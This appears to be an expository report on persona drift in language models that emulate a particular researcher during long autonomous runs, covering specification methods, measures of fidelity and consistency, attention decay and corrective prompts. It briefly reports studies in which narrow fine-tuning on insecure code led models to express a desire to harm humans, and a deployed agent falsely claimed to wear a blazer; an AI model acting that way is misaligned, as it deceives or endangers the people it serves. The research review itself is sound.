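# Persona drift when a language model simulates a particular person over a long autonomous run

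## How a language model is set to work as a particular person

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, including the words of a particular person. Someone can instruct the model to act as a named researcher, give it a research problem and leave it to run experiments for hours. The character the model displays may change during the run. Persona drift is a change of this kind that is not a response to new evidence or reasons.

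The *original* is the real person the model is meant to simulate. The *persona specification* is the text, examples or training data that define whom the model should act as. An *emulated researcher* is a model set up to do research as a particular researcher would. Most experiments on drift have instead used fictional characters, invented profiles, or the helpful AI character that models show by default. Their results may or may not carry over to emulated researchers.

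### Why emulate a researcher

A good researcher has limited working hours, and an emulation could do more of the same kind of work and judge it as that person would. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents (models that act through software tools) succeeded in October at 46% of research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, up from 23% in March, but it still describes humans as central to the work. Models' judgment seems to lag behind their ability to do the work. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had models design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review.

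Emulating a particular person is appealing because the model might supply her judgment as well as labor. One argument is that people could also extend their existing trust in her to the emulation. Neither benefit is automatic, because naming a scientist in an instruction does not give a model a skill it lacks.

Take an invented researcher, Ruth Okerlund. No such person exists. Suppose that she studies how to train language models, and that her colleagues have recorded five things about her:

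- She gives 20% credence to the hypothesis that a training trick which helps a small model will usually help a large one. That is, she thinks the chance that it is true is one in five.
- She believes no result until she has run a control, the same experiment with the labels in the training data shuffled, which ought to wipe out any real effect.
- She abandons a line of work after two failed replications.
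- She distrusts a popular multiple-choice benchmark, and she has a reason: a program that reads only the answer options, and never the questions, gets most of the items right.
- She writes short declarative sentences.

An emulation could write exactly like Okerlund and have lost everything else on the list, and an onlooker would notice some losses much sooner than others. The prose style is visible in any paragraph. The control matters only when a result comes in, and the replication rule matters only at the second failure, if something has kept count of the first. The 20% might never come up unless somebody asked for it.

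### From text prediction to the default assistant

Developers begin with *pre-training*, in which a model learns from an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the start of a document. To produce text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the cycle repeats.

Good prediction of human writing seems to require some model of humans. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants himself. A sensible continuation depends on what David wants and on what Linda does not know. Continuing a speech by Barack Obama likewise takes a model of Barack Obama. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model learns to simulate *personas*, and they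 count real people among them. The capacity to write as a particular person therefore comes before the familiar chat assistant does. (Obama, of course, left a great deal of text to learn from. A working scientist with a dozen papers leaves very little.)

A model fresh from pre-training can already serve as a crude assistant if someone formats its input as a dialogue between a user and a helpful AI. In *post-training*, the stage that turns this text predictor into an assistant, developers give the model many such dialogues and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make helpful and accurate responses more likely and harmful ones less likely. Some developers also shape personality at this stage. Interconnects' *Character training* quotes Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as saying it first did this with Claude 3, aiming to add traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness.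 The resulting character is the *default assistant*, the one a model shows when no other persona is assigned.

Marks and colleagues hold that the assistant is itself a persona, which post-training selects and refines from those learned in pre-training. Some of their evidence is behavior that nobody would have trained for. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". Another Claude model, which was running a vending-machine business, promised a customer delivery "in person" and said it was wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic's *persona selection model*, a plainer account of the same theory, describes human-like behavior as the default outcome of training rather than something developers must work to instill.

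Marks and colleagues acknowledge that it is unsettled how complete the theory is. On a rival view, the underlying model has some agency of its own and is only playing the role of the assistant. The dispute matters for emulation because, if the persona selection account is right, Okerlund and the default assistant are the same sort of thing, and a specification could in principle replace the assistant with Okerlund. The assistant would still have an advantage, because the developer has spent all of post-training on it.

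### Three ways to specify a person

The easiest way to specify the person a model should simulate is to describe them in a few sentences in the system prompt, a block of instructions at the start of the model's context. The *context* is all the text that the model can read when it produces its next output.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, set up eight fictional characters in this way, including the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt. They chose fictional characters because existing benchmarks document them well and readers can recognize them. This choice probably makes the method look more effective than it would be for an unknown person. Pre-training text contains a good deal about HAL 9000 but would contain almost nothing about someone named Ruth Okerlund, so the model would fill every gap in her description with whatever training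 had made likely.

A model told to play a researcher may well fill the gaps in the description with its default assistant persona. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models from 2024 and 2025 on 275 generic roles, from gamer to oracle, rather than on particular people, with five system prompts for each role. For 50 roles close to the default assistant, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, the study also asked the models introspective questions like "Who are you?" The models typically took on the job but kept the AI identity, so a model playing a lawyer would introduce itself as a language model able to give legal advice. An emulated researcher based on a description may therefore begin its run as the default assistant with a job title, before any drift occurs. A detailed portrait of one person might work better than a generic role.

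Instead of describing Okerlund, one can put her papers, her emails or a long interview with her into the context and have the model continue from them. This works because the model is still predicting text, and forty pages of her words are likely to be followed by more of them. Early assistants depended on the same effect. Marks and colleagues describe a prompt of fourteen sample conversations with a helpful AI, which was enough to make a model answer helpfully.

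Samples of a person's own words show things that no one describing her would think to write down, such as how she hedges or what she finds funny. They can also omit facts about her that a description would state in a line. Published papers record the experiments that worked, so Okerlund's rule about failed replications may appear in none of them, though an interviewer could ask her about it. Samples also use many tokens. Two hours of talk at 150 words a minute is 18,000 words, or roughly 24,000 tokens, which is nearly a fifth of the 131,000-token limit of several models that Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested.

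The remaining method is *fine-tuning*, further training on text by or about the original. It changes the model's parameters, so the persona no longer depends on what is in the context. However, it is hard to control what the model learns. Marks and colleagues review experiments in which narrow training had broad effects on the assistant character. Models trained to write insecure code then expressed a desire to harm humans, and training on archaic bird names led a model to state that the United States has 38 states. Their explanation is that training on a response strengthens whatever sort of character would have given it. If that also holds for real people, fine-tuning on Okerlund's papers would strengthen every sort of character who might have written them, including some who trust the benchmark.

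Plain statements about a person may help to narrow the range of characters the model could simulate. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German", an experiment that Marks and colleagues also recount. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no demonstrations of German replies. Someone training a model on Okerlund's papers could likewise add a few hundred sentences that state her rules outright. However, Pangolin was an invented assistant with a single trait, and a scientist's habits of judgment are much harder to teach.

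The RLHF Book lecture *An Introduction to Character Training* ranks the ways of controlling character by effect and effort. Prompting is lowest ("Gets shockingly far, but not stable"), direct manipulation of the model's internal numerical state is in the middle, and training is highest. The ranking is a practitioner's summary, not a measurement, and it concerns characters that developers train into their assistants. One can also combine the methods, for instance by fine-tuning on the papers and stating the 20% credence in the system prompt.

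### What happens in an autonomous run

A model by itself only produces text. To do research it needs a *scaffold*, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and decides what enters its context. Suppose that the task is to find out whether a certain training trick works on a large model. A run then goes roughly like this:

1. The scaffold assembles the context: the persona specification, the task and a list of the available tools.
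2. The scaffold sends the context to the model. This is a *model call*. The model writes some reasoning, its *chain of thought*, and then a *tool call*, which is a request in a fixed format to do something such as start a training script.
3. The scaffold carries out the request and adds the *tool result* to the context. The result might be a table of accuracies, an error message or three thousand lines of log.
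4. The scaffold calls the model again with the longer context, and the cycle continues.
5. Now and then the model writes notes to a file, which it can read back later through another tool call.
6. When the context nears its maximum length, the scaffold replaces much of it with a shorter summary so that the run can go on. This is *compaction*, and details that neither the summary nor the notes preserve drop out of view.

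An *agent step* is one model output together with the tool result that comes back. Ordinarily, the model's parameters stay fixed throughout a run, and it retains nothing else from one call to the next. At step 400, an Okerlund emulation can therefore apply the two-replication rule only if the rule is in its parameters or context and the context records how many replications have failed.

A *user turn* is something different: a message from a person. Luz de Araujo and colleagues write a conversation as

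$$r_t = f_\theta(p, h_{t-1}, u_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the model's response in round $t$, $f_\theta$ is the model with its parameters $\theta$, $p$ is the system message that assigns the persona, $h_{t-1}$ is the history of all earlier messages and responses, and $u_t$ is the user's new message. An autonomous run has nearly the same form, with a tool result in the place of $u_t$ at almost every step. A single user turn ("find out whether this trick works on the large model") can set off hundreds of agent steps during which no person writes a word. An interviewer's question about a benchmark calls for Okerlund's opinion of it. An error message calls for a corrected line of code, and Okerlund's correction might look like anyone else's.

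In both cases $p$ stays the same length while $h$ grows. A 500-token description makes up 0.5% of a 100,000-token context. Luz de Araujo and colleagues generated dialogues of more than 100 rounds, and the longest for each model had between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens. An agent can add as many tokens in a few steps by opening large files, so a result stated in rounds of conversation can't be converted into a number of agent steps.

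### How long the runs are

The usual measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an agent has a given chance of completing, based on how long the task takes a human expert. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks then in use. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the new suite adds much longer and more open-ended tasks.

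Those tasks are mostly well-specified software problems that a computer can score, and everyday research is messier. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures that Google and OpenAI released about their own internal tasks. It finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap between these results and those on the software tasks comes from his stricter success rate, but he reports a gap of more than thirtyfold even when both are measured at 80%. OpenAI's own estimate of success on tasks that take a person four to eight hours was 35% in October. On these numbers, a model emulating a researcher and given a day's work would often fail for reasons unrelated to the person it emulates.

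A time horizon also doesn't measure how long an agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. It doesn't report exact agent times, which vary greatly with the provider and setup. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't indicate how many steps an agent takes, and those steps fill the context around a persona specification.

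## What persona drift is and how it is measured

Persona drift is a change during a run that is not a response to evidence or reasons, so showing it requires at least two observations from the same run and a way to rule out other causes of the difference between them. It also requires distinguishing fidelity from consistency. *Fidelity* is how closely the model's words and decisions match those of the original person or the specified character. *Consistency* is how closely the model's later behavior matches its earlier behavior, whether or not either is faithful.

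Fidelity to the original and fidelity to the specification can differ. If Okerlund's colleagues misremember her 20% credence as 40% and the specification includes their error, an emulation that always answers 40% is faithful to the specification but wrong about her. Most drift studies can only measure fidelity to the specification because their characters are invented.

### Consistent but unfaithful, faithful but inconsistent

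Suppose Okerlund thinks a trick that helps a small model has a 20% chance of also helping a large one, and someone asks an Okerlund emulation for this probability at four points in a run. An emulation that answers 50% every time is consistent, but it was unfaithful from the start. One that answers 5%, 35%, 10% and 30% averages exactly 20%, but each answer is off by 10 or 15 percentage points.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, measure the two properties separately. They had models play invented patients, students and conversation partners, and used another model as a judge. Their first score compares each line of dialogue with the persona prompt:

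$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(P, r_t)$$

Here $P$ is the prompt, $r_t$ is the character's line at turn $t$, $T$ is the number of lines, and $J$ is 1 if the judge finds the two compatible and 0 if not. Another score compares each line with all the earlier ones:

$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Abdulhai and colleagues call both scores consistency, but the first is what this report calls fidelity to the specification.

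The second formula is strict because it takes a minimum, so a line scores zero if it contradicts even one earlier line. For example, in a ten-line dialogue, the emulation might praise the multiple-choice benchmark in its first line and then criticize it in the other nine, as Okerlund would. The prompt-to-line score would be 0.9, and the line-to-line score would be 0 because every later line contradicts the first. If the emulation praised the benchmark in all ten lines, the prompt-to-line score would be 0 and the line-to-line score would be 1.

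### What drift is not

A bad score at step 400 is evidence of drift only if the score at step 1 was better, because an emulation that never resembled Okerlund can't have drifted away from her. Poor fidelity at the start seems to be common. *MatrAIx* (2026), which simulates people from invented profiles, compared the age band that agents reported for themselves with the one in their profile. The two matched 16.3% of the time for GPT 5.5 and 16.9% for Opus 4.8, about the same as the 16.7% expected from guessing.

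Random variation can also look like drift. The software picks each token partly by chance, so two answers to the same question from the same context may differ. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had models play students with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), and model judges rated the symptoms on a 54-point scale. The first ratings in otherwise identical conversations had a standard deviation of about 4.3 points, and the study used that figure as the smallest change that would trigger a correction. A change of that size in a single conversation could still be chance. Researchers usually address this by asking several times at each point and averaging over many runs.

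Models also get worse at many things as their contexts grow, whatever character they are playing. If by step 400 the emulation has forgotten both Okerlund's rule about failed replications and which dataset it is using, the loss may have little to do with the persona, and fixing it might take better notes rather than a better specification.

A person's behavior also normally varies with the situation. Okerlund might be curt in a lab notebook and gentle with a student who has just lost a week of work. A change of tone counts as drift only if she would not have made it in the same situation, so a fair comparison needs similar situations early and late in the run. Such situations can be hard to find in a long stretch of debugging, which rarely calls for gentleness.

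The definition also excludes an honest change of mind. If the emulation raises its credence from the 20% in its specification to 45% after a large experiment succeeds, that may be exactly what Okerlund would have done.

### Probe answers and the SPASM score

A *probe* is a fixed question put to the model at several points of a run to see whether its answers have changed. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two chatbots, each with its own system prompt, talk for eight rounds. At each round they replaced the partner's message with a probe and scored the new answer with a short program. If the system prompt told a chatbot to always reply in French, for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. These scores take little compute and are exactly repeatable, but most of a scientist's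 habits are harder to detect than the language of an answer.

Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, adapted the method to open-ended answers. Their personas were invented clients looking for advice, and the probes asked what values guide the client's decisions, how the client copes with stress, and what motivates the client at this stage of life. The scoring relies on an *embedding model*, which converts a text into a long list of numbers. One can treat the list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and texts with similar meanings tend to get arrows that point in similar directions. The procedure is:

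1. Before the conversation starts, ask the model the probe question and keep the answer, $A^{(0)}$, as the baseline.
2. At turn $t$, ask the same question again, with the persona prompt and the whole conversation so far in the context. This produces $A^{(t)}$.
3. Compute the cosine distance between the embeddings $E$ of the two answers:

$$\text{Drift}^{(t)} = 1 - \cos\big(E(A^{(0)}),\, E(A^{(t)})\big)$$

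4. Plot the result against $t$ and take the area under the curve as the total for the conversation.

The distance is 0 if the two arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. If the probes are evenly spaced, the area is roughly proportional to the sum of the distances, so an earlier change gives a larger area. For example, distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3 add up to 1.0, while distances of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.3 add up to 0.4, although both conversations end at 0.3. Luo and Laban set the sampling temperature to zero for the probes, which removes most of the random variation.

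The SPASM score measures consistency, because the baseline is the model's own first answer. If an Okerlund emulation first says that it trusts the benchmark and repeats this word for word at every probe, its score is a perfect 0. If it instead reads her papers and corrects itself, the score gets worse. To measure fidelity, one would replace $A^{(0)}$ with an answer $A^{*}$ that Okerlund gave in an interview, and compute $1 - \cos(E(A^{*}), E(A^{(t)}))$. For their third score, Abdulhai and colleagues similarly have a judge compare the answers implied by the dialogue with answers taken from the persona prompt.

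Whichever baseline is used, the score is reliable only if embeddings barely change when a text is paraphrased, as Luo and Laban's justification assumes, and do change when its meaning changes. The second condition is doubtful when the meaning depends on a single number or a "not". For example, "I give this hypothesis 20%" and "I give this hypothesis 80%" share nearly all their words. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models' answers with expert-validated reference answers and found that automated text-similarity metrics explained less than 2% of the variance in human ratings of fidelity. That study involved no personas, but I see little reason to expect the metrics to do better on Okerlund's views about replication. For a credence, it is safer to extract the numbers and calculate the difference.

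### Questionnaires and raters

Personality questionnaires provide a standard set of questions with a published scoring key. Researchers have given models Big Five tests, which measure five broad personality traits, during long dialogues. The answers show how a model describes the character it is playing, which may differ from how that character behaves.

*LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) tested this with student personas that had low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms. At three points in a nine-turn conversation, the model filled in a symptom questionnaire, and three other models, which were not told the persona, rated the preceding dialogue using the observer version of the same questionnaire. Both scales ran from 0 to 36. For the high-symptom students in free conversation, the questionnaire score changed by 0.1 points, while the observers'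 score fell by 4.0. An earlier paper by Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, *Stable Personas* (2026), found a similar difference between self-reports and observer ratings with seven models.

The fall in the observers' score is not clear proof of drift either. The score fell by only 0.1 points when Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues replaced the free conversation with fixed questions about lectures, group work and homework. They acknowledge that the students may have had fewer occasions to show distraction as the free conversation went on. The fixed questions could also have prompted the behavior they were meant to measure.

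A questionnaire score can be misleading on its own. In the same study, a model told only "You are a student", with no mention of symptoms, averaged 18.2 on the questionnaire, while models with the moderate-symptom persona averaged 18.0. The observers' scores were 4.4 for the student and 16.6 for the moderate-symptom persona, so the specification had an effect that the questionnaire scores alone did not reveal.

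Raters have the advantage of looking at behavior. Human experts are expensive, so most studies use models as judges, which seems to work reasonably well for a narrow checklist. In another part of the same study, models playing employees described a typical workday, and five psychologists and the three model judges rated 20 of these narratives. They agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation of 0.95 (1 is perfect agreement), although the confidence interval ran from 0.57 to 0.99.

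Recognizing a particular individual is harder. In *PersonaEval*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave model judges two-turn exchanges, mostly from novels and screenplays, and asked them to identify the speaker from a short list of candidates with detailed profiles. The best model was right 68.8% of the time, compared with 90.8% for people. The models dated from mid-2025, and the researchers kept only cases that another model found difficult, so the 68.8% figure doesn't estimate how well today's judges would do on ordinary transcripts. But an Okerlund judge would face the same kind of task, with much less information than a reader of a famous novel has.

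A single overall score also doesn't show which traits the model has lost. A judge who rates how much it "sounds like" Okerlund out of ten could be giving most of the points for short sentences. *Do LLMs Understand Personality?* (2026) criticizes the common practice of having a judge assign one holistic score and argues for scoring separate dimensions. For Okerlund, the obvious dimensions are the five items on her list.

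### Attributing text to a speaker

Methods developed for disputed authorship can also test whether a passage looks as if a given person wrote it. *Back in Style* (Konnelly, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) applied these methods to eight invented customer types, such as the Anxious Inquirer and the Frustrated Complainer. Its program counts short sequences of characters, which reflect spelling, word endings and common small words more than subject matter. It then calculates how often two conversations by the same persona are more alike than two by different personas. A result of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation.

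When the prompt described the customers in the usual way, with adjectives and example phrases, the nine text models scored between 0.40 and 0.57. Specifying how often each customer should hedge, apologize or type in capitals raised the best score to 0.67. The personas were often barely distinguishable to begin with, so a drift study using this measure would have little room to detect a decline.

A model can keep its personas distinct and still portray them incorrectly. With the descriptive prompts, three models used capitals most for the customers who were supposed to use them least. Konnelly and colleagues therefore check separately whether the personas rank in the intended order on each feature. The separation score also correlated strongly with average transcript length (0.79) across the study's five customer-service agents, though that is only five data points. Anyone comparing the start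 of a run with its end should cut both samples to the same length.

One could compare an emulated researcher's output late in the run with the original researcher's own writing and with that of her colleagues. This would be a decent test of *register*, the manner of speech. It would show whether an emulation of Okerlund still used her short declarative sentences, but not whether it still ran her shuffled-label control.

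Some simulations let the model keep and edit a description of its own character, and the edits are a record of change. In *MicroVerse*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) study such edits and caution that these alone don't show that the model's values or actions have changed.

### Asking without disturbing the run

A probe can change the drift it measures. Asking an emulation about its standards of evidence puts Okerlund's standards back into its context, a few tokens before its next decision. Results from Leins and colleagues suggest that the effect could be large. A two-sentence reminder to stay in character, with no new information about the persona, slowed the decline of their simulated students by 22% to 27%. A wrong answer might instead increase drift by setting a precedent that the model then follows.

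The solution is to question a copy of the run. The researcher saves the context at step 400, adds the probe to a copy, collects the answers and deletes the copy. The original run continues without the probe in its context. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues gave their questionnaires this way. If the agent can run tools, the researcher also needs to copy its files, or the agent may change the real ones while answering.

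Copies don't show why an answer changed. A *length-matched control*, in which the same specification is followed by the same amount of other text, helps separate the effect of a run's content from the effect of its length. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of long coding sessions, used meaningless filler with the same number of characters, divided into turns in the same way. If the emulation stays close to Okerlund after 100,000 tokens of filler but not after 100,000 tokens of research, length alone can't explain the drift. The comparison doesn't show which part of the research caused it. A transcript from an unrelated project would be a useful additional control, since it would help test whether other real work has the same effect.

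### A worked score

Even a good measure of fidelity needs a baseline, such as the score of the same model with no persona. Suppose Okerlund has answered 100 questions about research decisions, and her emulation matches 80 of her answers at the start of a run and 60 at turn 50. The model with no persona matches 45, because any competent researcher would agree with her about many things.

| Illustrative case | Fidelity |
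|---|---|
| Emulation at the start | 0.80 |
| Emulation at turn 50 | 0.60 |
| Same model with no persona | 0.45 |

On the raw scores, the emulation has kept 0.60/0.80, or 75%, of its fidelity. But the specification was never responsible for the first 45 points. What it added was the difference between 0.80 and 0.45, and the share of that advantage remaining at turn 50 is

$$R_{50} = \frac{F_{50} - B}{F_0 - B} = \frac{0.60 - 0.45}{0.80 - 0.45} \approx 0.43$$

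where $F$ is the emulation's fidelity and $B$ is the fidelity of the model with no persona. The emulation has lost 57% of what the specification gave it, against the 25% that the raw scores suggest. At a fidelity of 0.45 the raw figure would still be 56%, and nothing of the persona's advantage would be left.

The calculation assumes that the model with no persona would still score 0.45 after 50 turns of the same work. That score might change, so it is better to measure it at both points and subtract each value from the emulation's score at the same turn. If the no-persona score had dropped to 0.40 by turn 50, the emulation's remaining advantage would be 0.20 out of the original 0.35, or 57%, and some of its decline would probably be general degradation.

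The ratio is also much noisier than the scores that go into it. With 100 questions, each score has a standard error of 4 or 5 points, so the 15-point gap at turn 50 has a standard error of about 7 points if the errors are independent. When a specification adds very little at the start, the denominator is close to zero and small errors in the scores can change the ratio a lot. The raw scores should therefore always appear beside the ratio.

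## How fast a character fades in conversation

Researchers have found anything from almost no drift to the loss of most of a character over a dozen or so replies. Much of the difference probably comes from measuring different things, since a model can keep obeying a one-line rule after it has stopped behaving like the person described in its specification.

### Two studies from 2024

Li and colleagues had pairs of chatbots talk and tested them at each round. In 200 conversations between copies of LLaMA-2-chat-70B, adherence to the system prompt fell significantly within eight rounds. GPT-3.5's adherence fell less, by 10%. The LLaMA chatbots also began to follow their partner's instructions. Only one of the study's five kinds of system prompt assigned a character. The others covered things like the reply's language, its format or facts to remember, so the result is mostly about instructions.

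Recent models do much better on instructions of this sort. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) tested whether models still followed a user's standing rule after a series of related requests that didn't repeat it. Seven models followed the rule an average of 90.9% of the time at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. Gemini 3.1 Pro was already at only 64% at turn 3 and fell to 54% at turn 12, so most of its failures were not drift. The other six averaged 95% at turn 3 and 96% at turn 12. In a longer test of those six, compliance was 94.4% at turn 12 and 90.3% at turn 50, a difference of three answers out of 72. The study is small, and some of the preprint's figures conflict. For example, the average for persona rules is 89.7% in the text and 95.2% in a table.

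Choi, Hong and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Examining Identity Drift in Conversations of LLM Agents* that larger models drift more. They compared nine models from the GPT, Llama, Mixtral and Qwen families. Two copies of a model discussed 36 personal themes taken from a psychological experiment on how strangers become close. After the 12th, 24th and 36th themes, the researchers gave the models 14 psychological questionnaires and counted how many of the 40 subscales showed no statistically significant change. For Llama 3.1, 23 subscales were stable in the 8-billion-parameter version, 6 in the 70-billion version and 7 in the 405-billion version. The larger Mixtral and Qwen models also had fewer stable subscales than the smaller ones.

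This comparison assigned no persona, so it concerns the default assistant. The small models often deflected the personal themes by saying that they were an AI, which left little for a questionnaire to detect. The large ones invented memories and regrets, then built on them. Part of the difference therefore comes from how readily the models took up the personal themes. The first measurement came a third of the way through, too late to catch any early drift.

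Choi and colleagues then gave personas to GPT-4o and the largest Llama model. Depending on the type of persona, GPT-4o went from 5 stable subscales to 2 or 6, and Llama from 7 to 10 or 16. Llama's improvement may be partly a statistical artifact, because each persona group had 10 conversations instead of 20, and a real change is less likely to reach significance in a smaller sample.

Later evidence on model size is thin. In Zhu and Yuan's test, GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.4% and the full GPT-5.4 scored 94.4%, and the smaller of two DeepSeek models also scored higher. This matches the direction Choi and colleagues reported, but each gap is only five answers out of 125, and the test measured rule-following, which is different from keeping an identity. Choi and colleagues' finding that a persona doesn't reliably help has more support. In *Can LLM Agents Maintain a Persona in Discourse?*, Bhandari,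 Fay and colleagues (2025) assigned pairs of agents high or low levels of the Big Five traits and had other models infer the traits from the agents' discussions. How well the traits held varied a lot with the combination of models and the setting.

### Attention decay

Li and colleagues suspected that their chatbots drifted because the system prompt had less and less influence on each new word. The models in these studies are *transformers*, which combine information from different parts of the context through components called *attention heads*. A model has many heads, arranged in layers. Each time the model produces a token, a head does three things:

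1. It compares the current position with every token in the context so far and gives each one a score $s$.
2. It converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It adds up information from all those tokens in proportion to their weights and passes the result on.

If the persona specification is the first $n$ tokens of the context, the weight $\alpha_{t,i}$ on token $i$ and the specification's total share $\pi(t)$ are

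$$\alpha_{t,i} = \frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t} e^{s_{t,j}}}, \qquad \pi(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_{t,i}$$

Attention weights add up to 1, so every new token takes a share that could have gone to the persona specification. A 600-token specification makes up 30% of a 2,000-token context and 0.5% of a 120,000-token one. If an attention head weighted all tokens equally, the specification would get those same shares of its attention.

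Heads don't weight tokens equally, however. If one head gives every persona token 20 times the weight of an ordinary token, the persona's share of that head's attention is 12,000/(12,000 + 1,400), or about 90%, in the short context and 12,000/(12,000 + 119,400), or about 9%, in the long one. That is still about a tenfold drop, but at 120,000 tokens the persona's share of attention is about 18 times its share of the tokens. Another head in the same model might give the persona almost no weight from the start.

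Li and colleagues measured $\pi(t)$ in one head of the smaller LLaMA-2-7B over 12 conversations. The share stayed nearly flat while the chatbot was writing a reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next, whereas equal weighting predicts a smooth decline. They explain this with a simplified geometric model in which the chatbot's tokens stay within the narrow range of directions that its prompt already occupies, while the other speaker's tokens widen that range. The experiment included no tools, but if this explanation is right, tool results could have the same effect in an autonomous run, because the chatbot doesn't write them either.

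Lin, Chiang and Lee (2025) found in *Style Amnesia* that attention fell even more steeply in a model that converses in speech. They told the model to speak slowly, and its average attention to that instruction fell from 8.55% in its first reply to 0.59% in its fourth. The model also followed the instruction less and less over those turns.

Attention and obedience fall together, but that doesn't prove that one causes the other, so Li and colleagues tried raising the attention directly. Their method, *split-softmax*, replaces the prompt's share of attention, $\pi$, with $\pi^k$, where $k$ is between 0 and 1, and scales down the weights on everything else. With $k = 0.5$, for example, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The chatbots then kept to their prompts better but scored somewhat lower on a general knowledge test. So attention to the prompt affects behavior, but this doesn't show that falling attention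 caused the drift, because extra attention might help whatever the original cause was.

Attention to the specification can also fall without the persona losing its influence. If an emulation has been writing like Okerlund for 400 steps, its context contains many pages in her style. The model can continue from those, so it might keep using her short sentences with almost no attention to the original description. But the context would have no examples of it following a rule that hasn't come up yet.

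### Remembered but not followed

A model may still be able to state an instruction it has stopped following. Lin and colleagues told GPT-4o mini to speak sadly throughout a conversation. It sounded sad 65 percentage points less often, on average, in its second to fourth replies than in its first, but it restated the instruction correctly every time they asked. Zhu and Yuan ran a similar check on copies of the conversations in which their models had broken a rule, and the model could still state the rule in 70 of 79 cases. At turn 50, models broke a numerical rule they could still recall in five cases. All five involved counting something within the reply, which looks more like poor execution than a fading instruction.

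These results show that the model can still access the instruction, but they don't rule out attention decay, because a question about the instruction may direct attention to it in a way that an ordinary request does not. Lin and colleagues found that having GPT-4o mini restate its instruction before each reply cut the loss in sadness from 65 points to 30. Either account predicts some improvement, since restating the instruction also puts it back near the end of the context.

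The model's own earlier output is another possible cause. Choi and colleagues think their larger models drifted because they treated details they had made up as facts about themselves. More generally, a text predictor that has just written an out-of-character reply should be more likely to write another. If this is the cause, a long stretch of neutral filler should do little harm, whereas it should do some if the cause is attention decay.

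Training may also pull the model away from characters who are difficult or unfriendly. Leins and colleagues suggest that models' learned tendency to be agreeable could contribute to drift, though they didn't test this. Zhu and Yuan attribute 71% of the persona failures they observed to the model abandoning its character after emotional messages from the user. Some of those replies may not be failures, since a real person would also change her tone.

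### A simulated student over 28 turns

The study by Leins and colleagues gives the clearest curve of persona drift for recent models. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each simulated students with high or moderate levels of ADHD symptoms. The student talked to a friend about the school day for 28 turns, 14 of them the student's. After every four turns, four model judges without access to the persona rated the symptoms in that stretch of dialogue. There were 1,200 conversations, 25 for each combination of model, symptom level and one of six conditions. In one condition the researchers did nothing to prevent drift, and in the other five they inserted different corrective messages.

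Without intervention, the average score fell 72%, from 27.5 out of 54 at turn 4 to 7.6 at turn 28. It dropped about 8 points between turns 4 and 8, then about 2.4 points every four turns, and was still falling when the conversations ended. Leins and colleagues contrast this continued decline with work by Dongre and colleagues, who reported that drift in their conversations leveled off.

The table leaves out two conditions in which the same corrective message, either the reminder or the persona text, arrived only when the score had moved far enough from its starting value. This timing made no clear difference overall.

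| Message to the simulated student | Score at turn 4 | Score at turn 28 | Reduction in rate of decline after turn 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Two-sentence reminder of the persona | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona text again | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| New instruction based on which symptoms had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The average score rose by only 0.8 points across intervals in which the full specification was repeated just before a reply. It fell by an average of 5.2 points across intervals without a repetition, though that figure includes the steep early drop. If distance from the specification were the only problem, repeating it should have restored the next reply to the original level. The small rise doesn't rule this out, because each repetition stayed in the context for only one reply and the judges rated two replies together, so a decline in one could have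 hidden a full recovery in the other.

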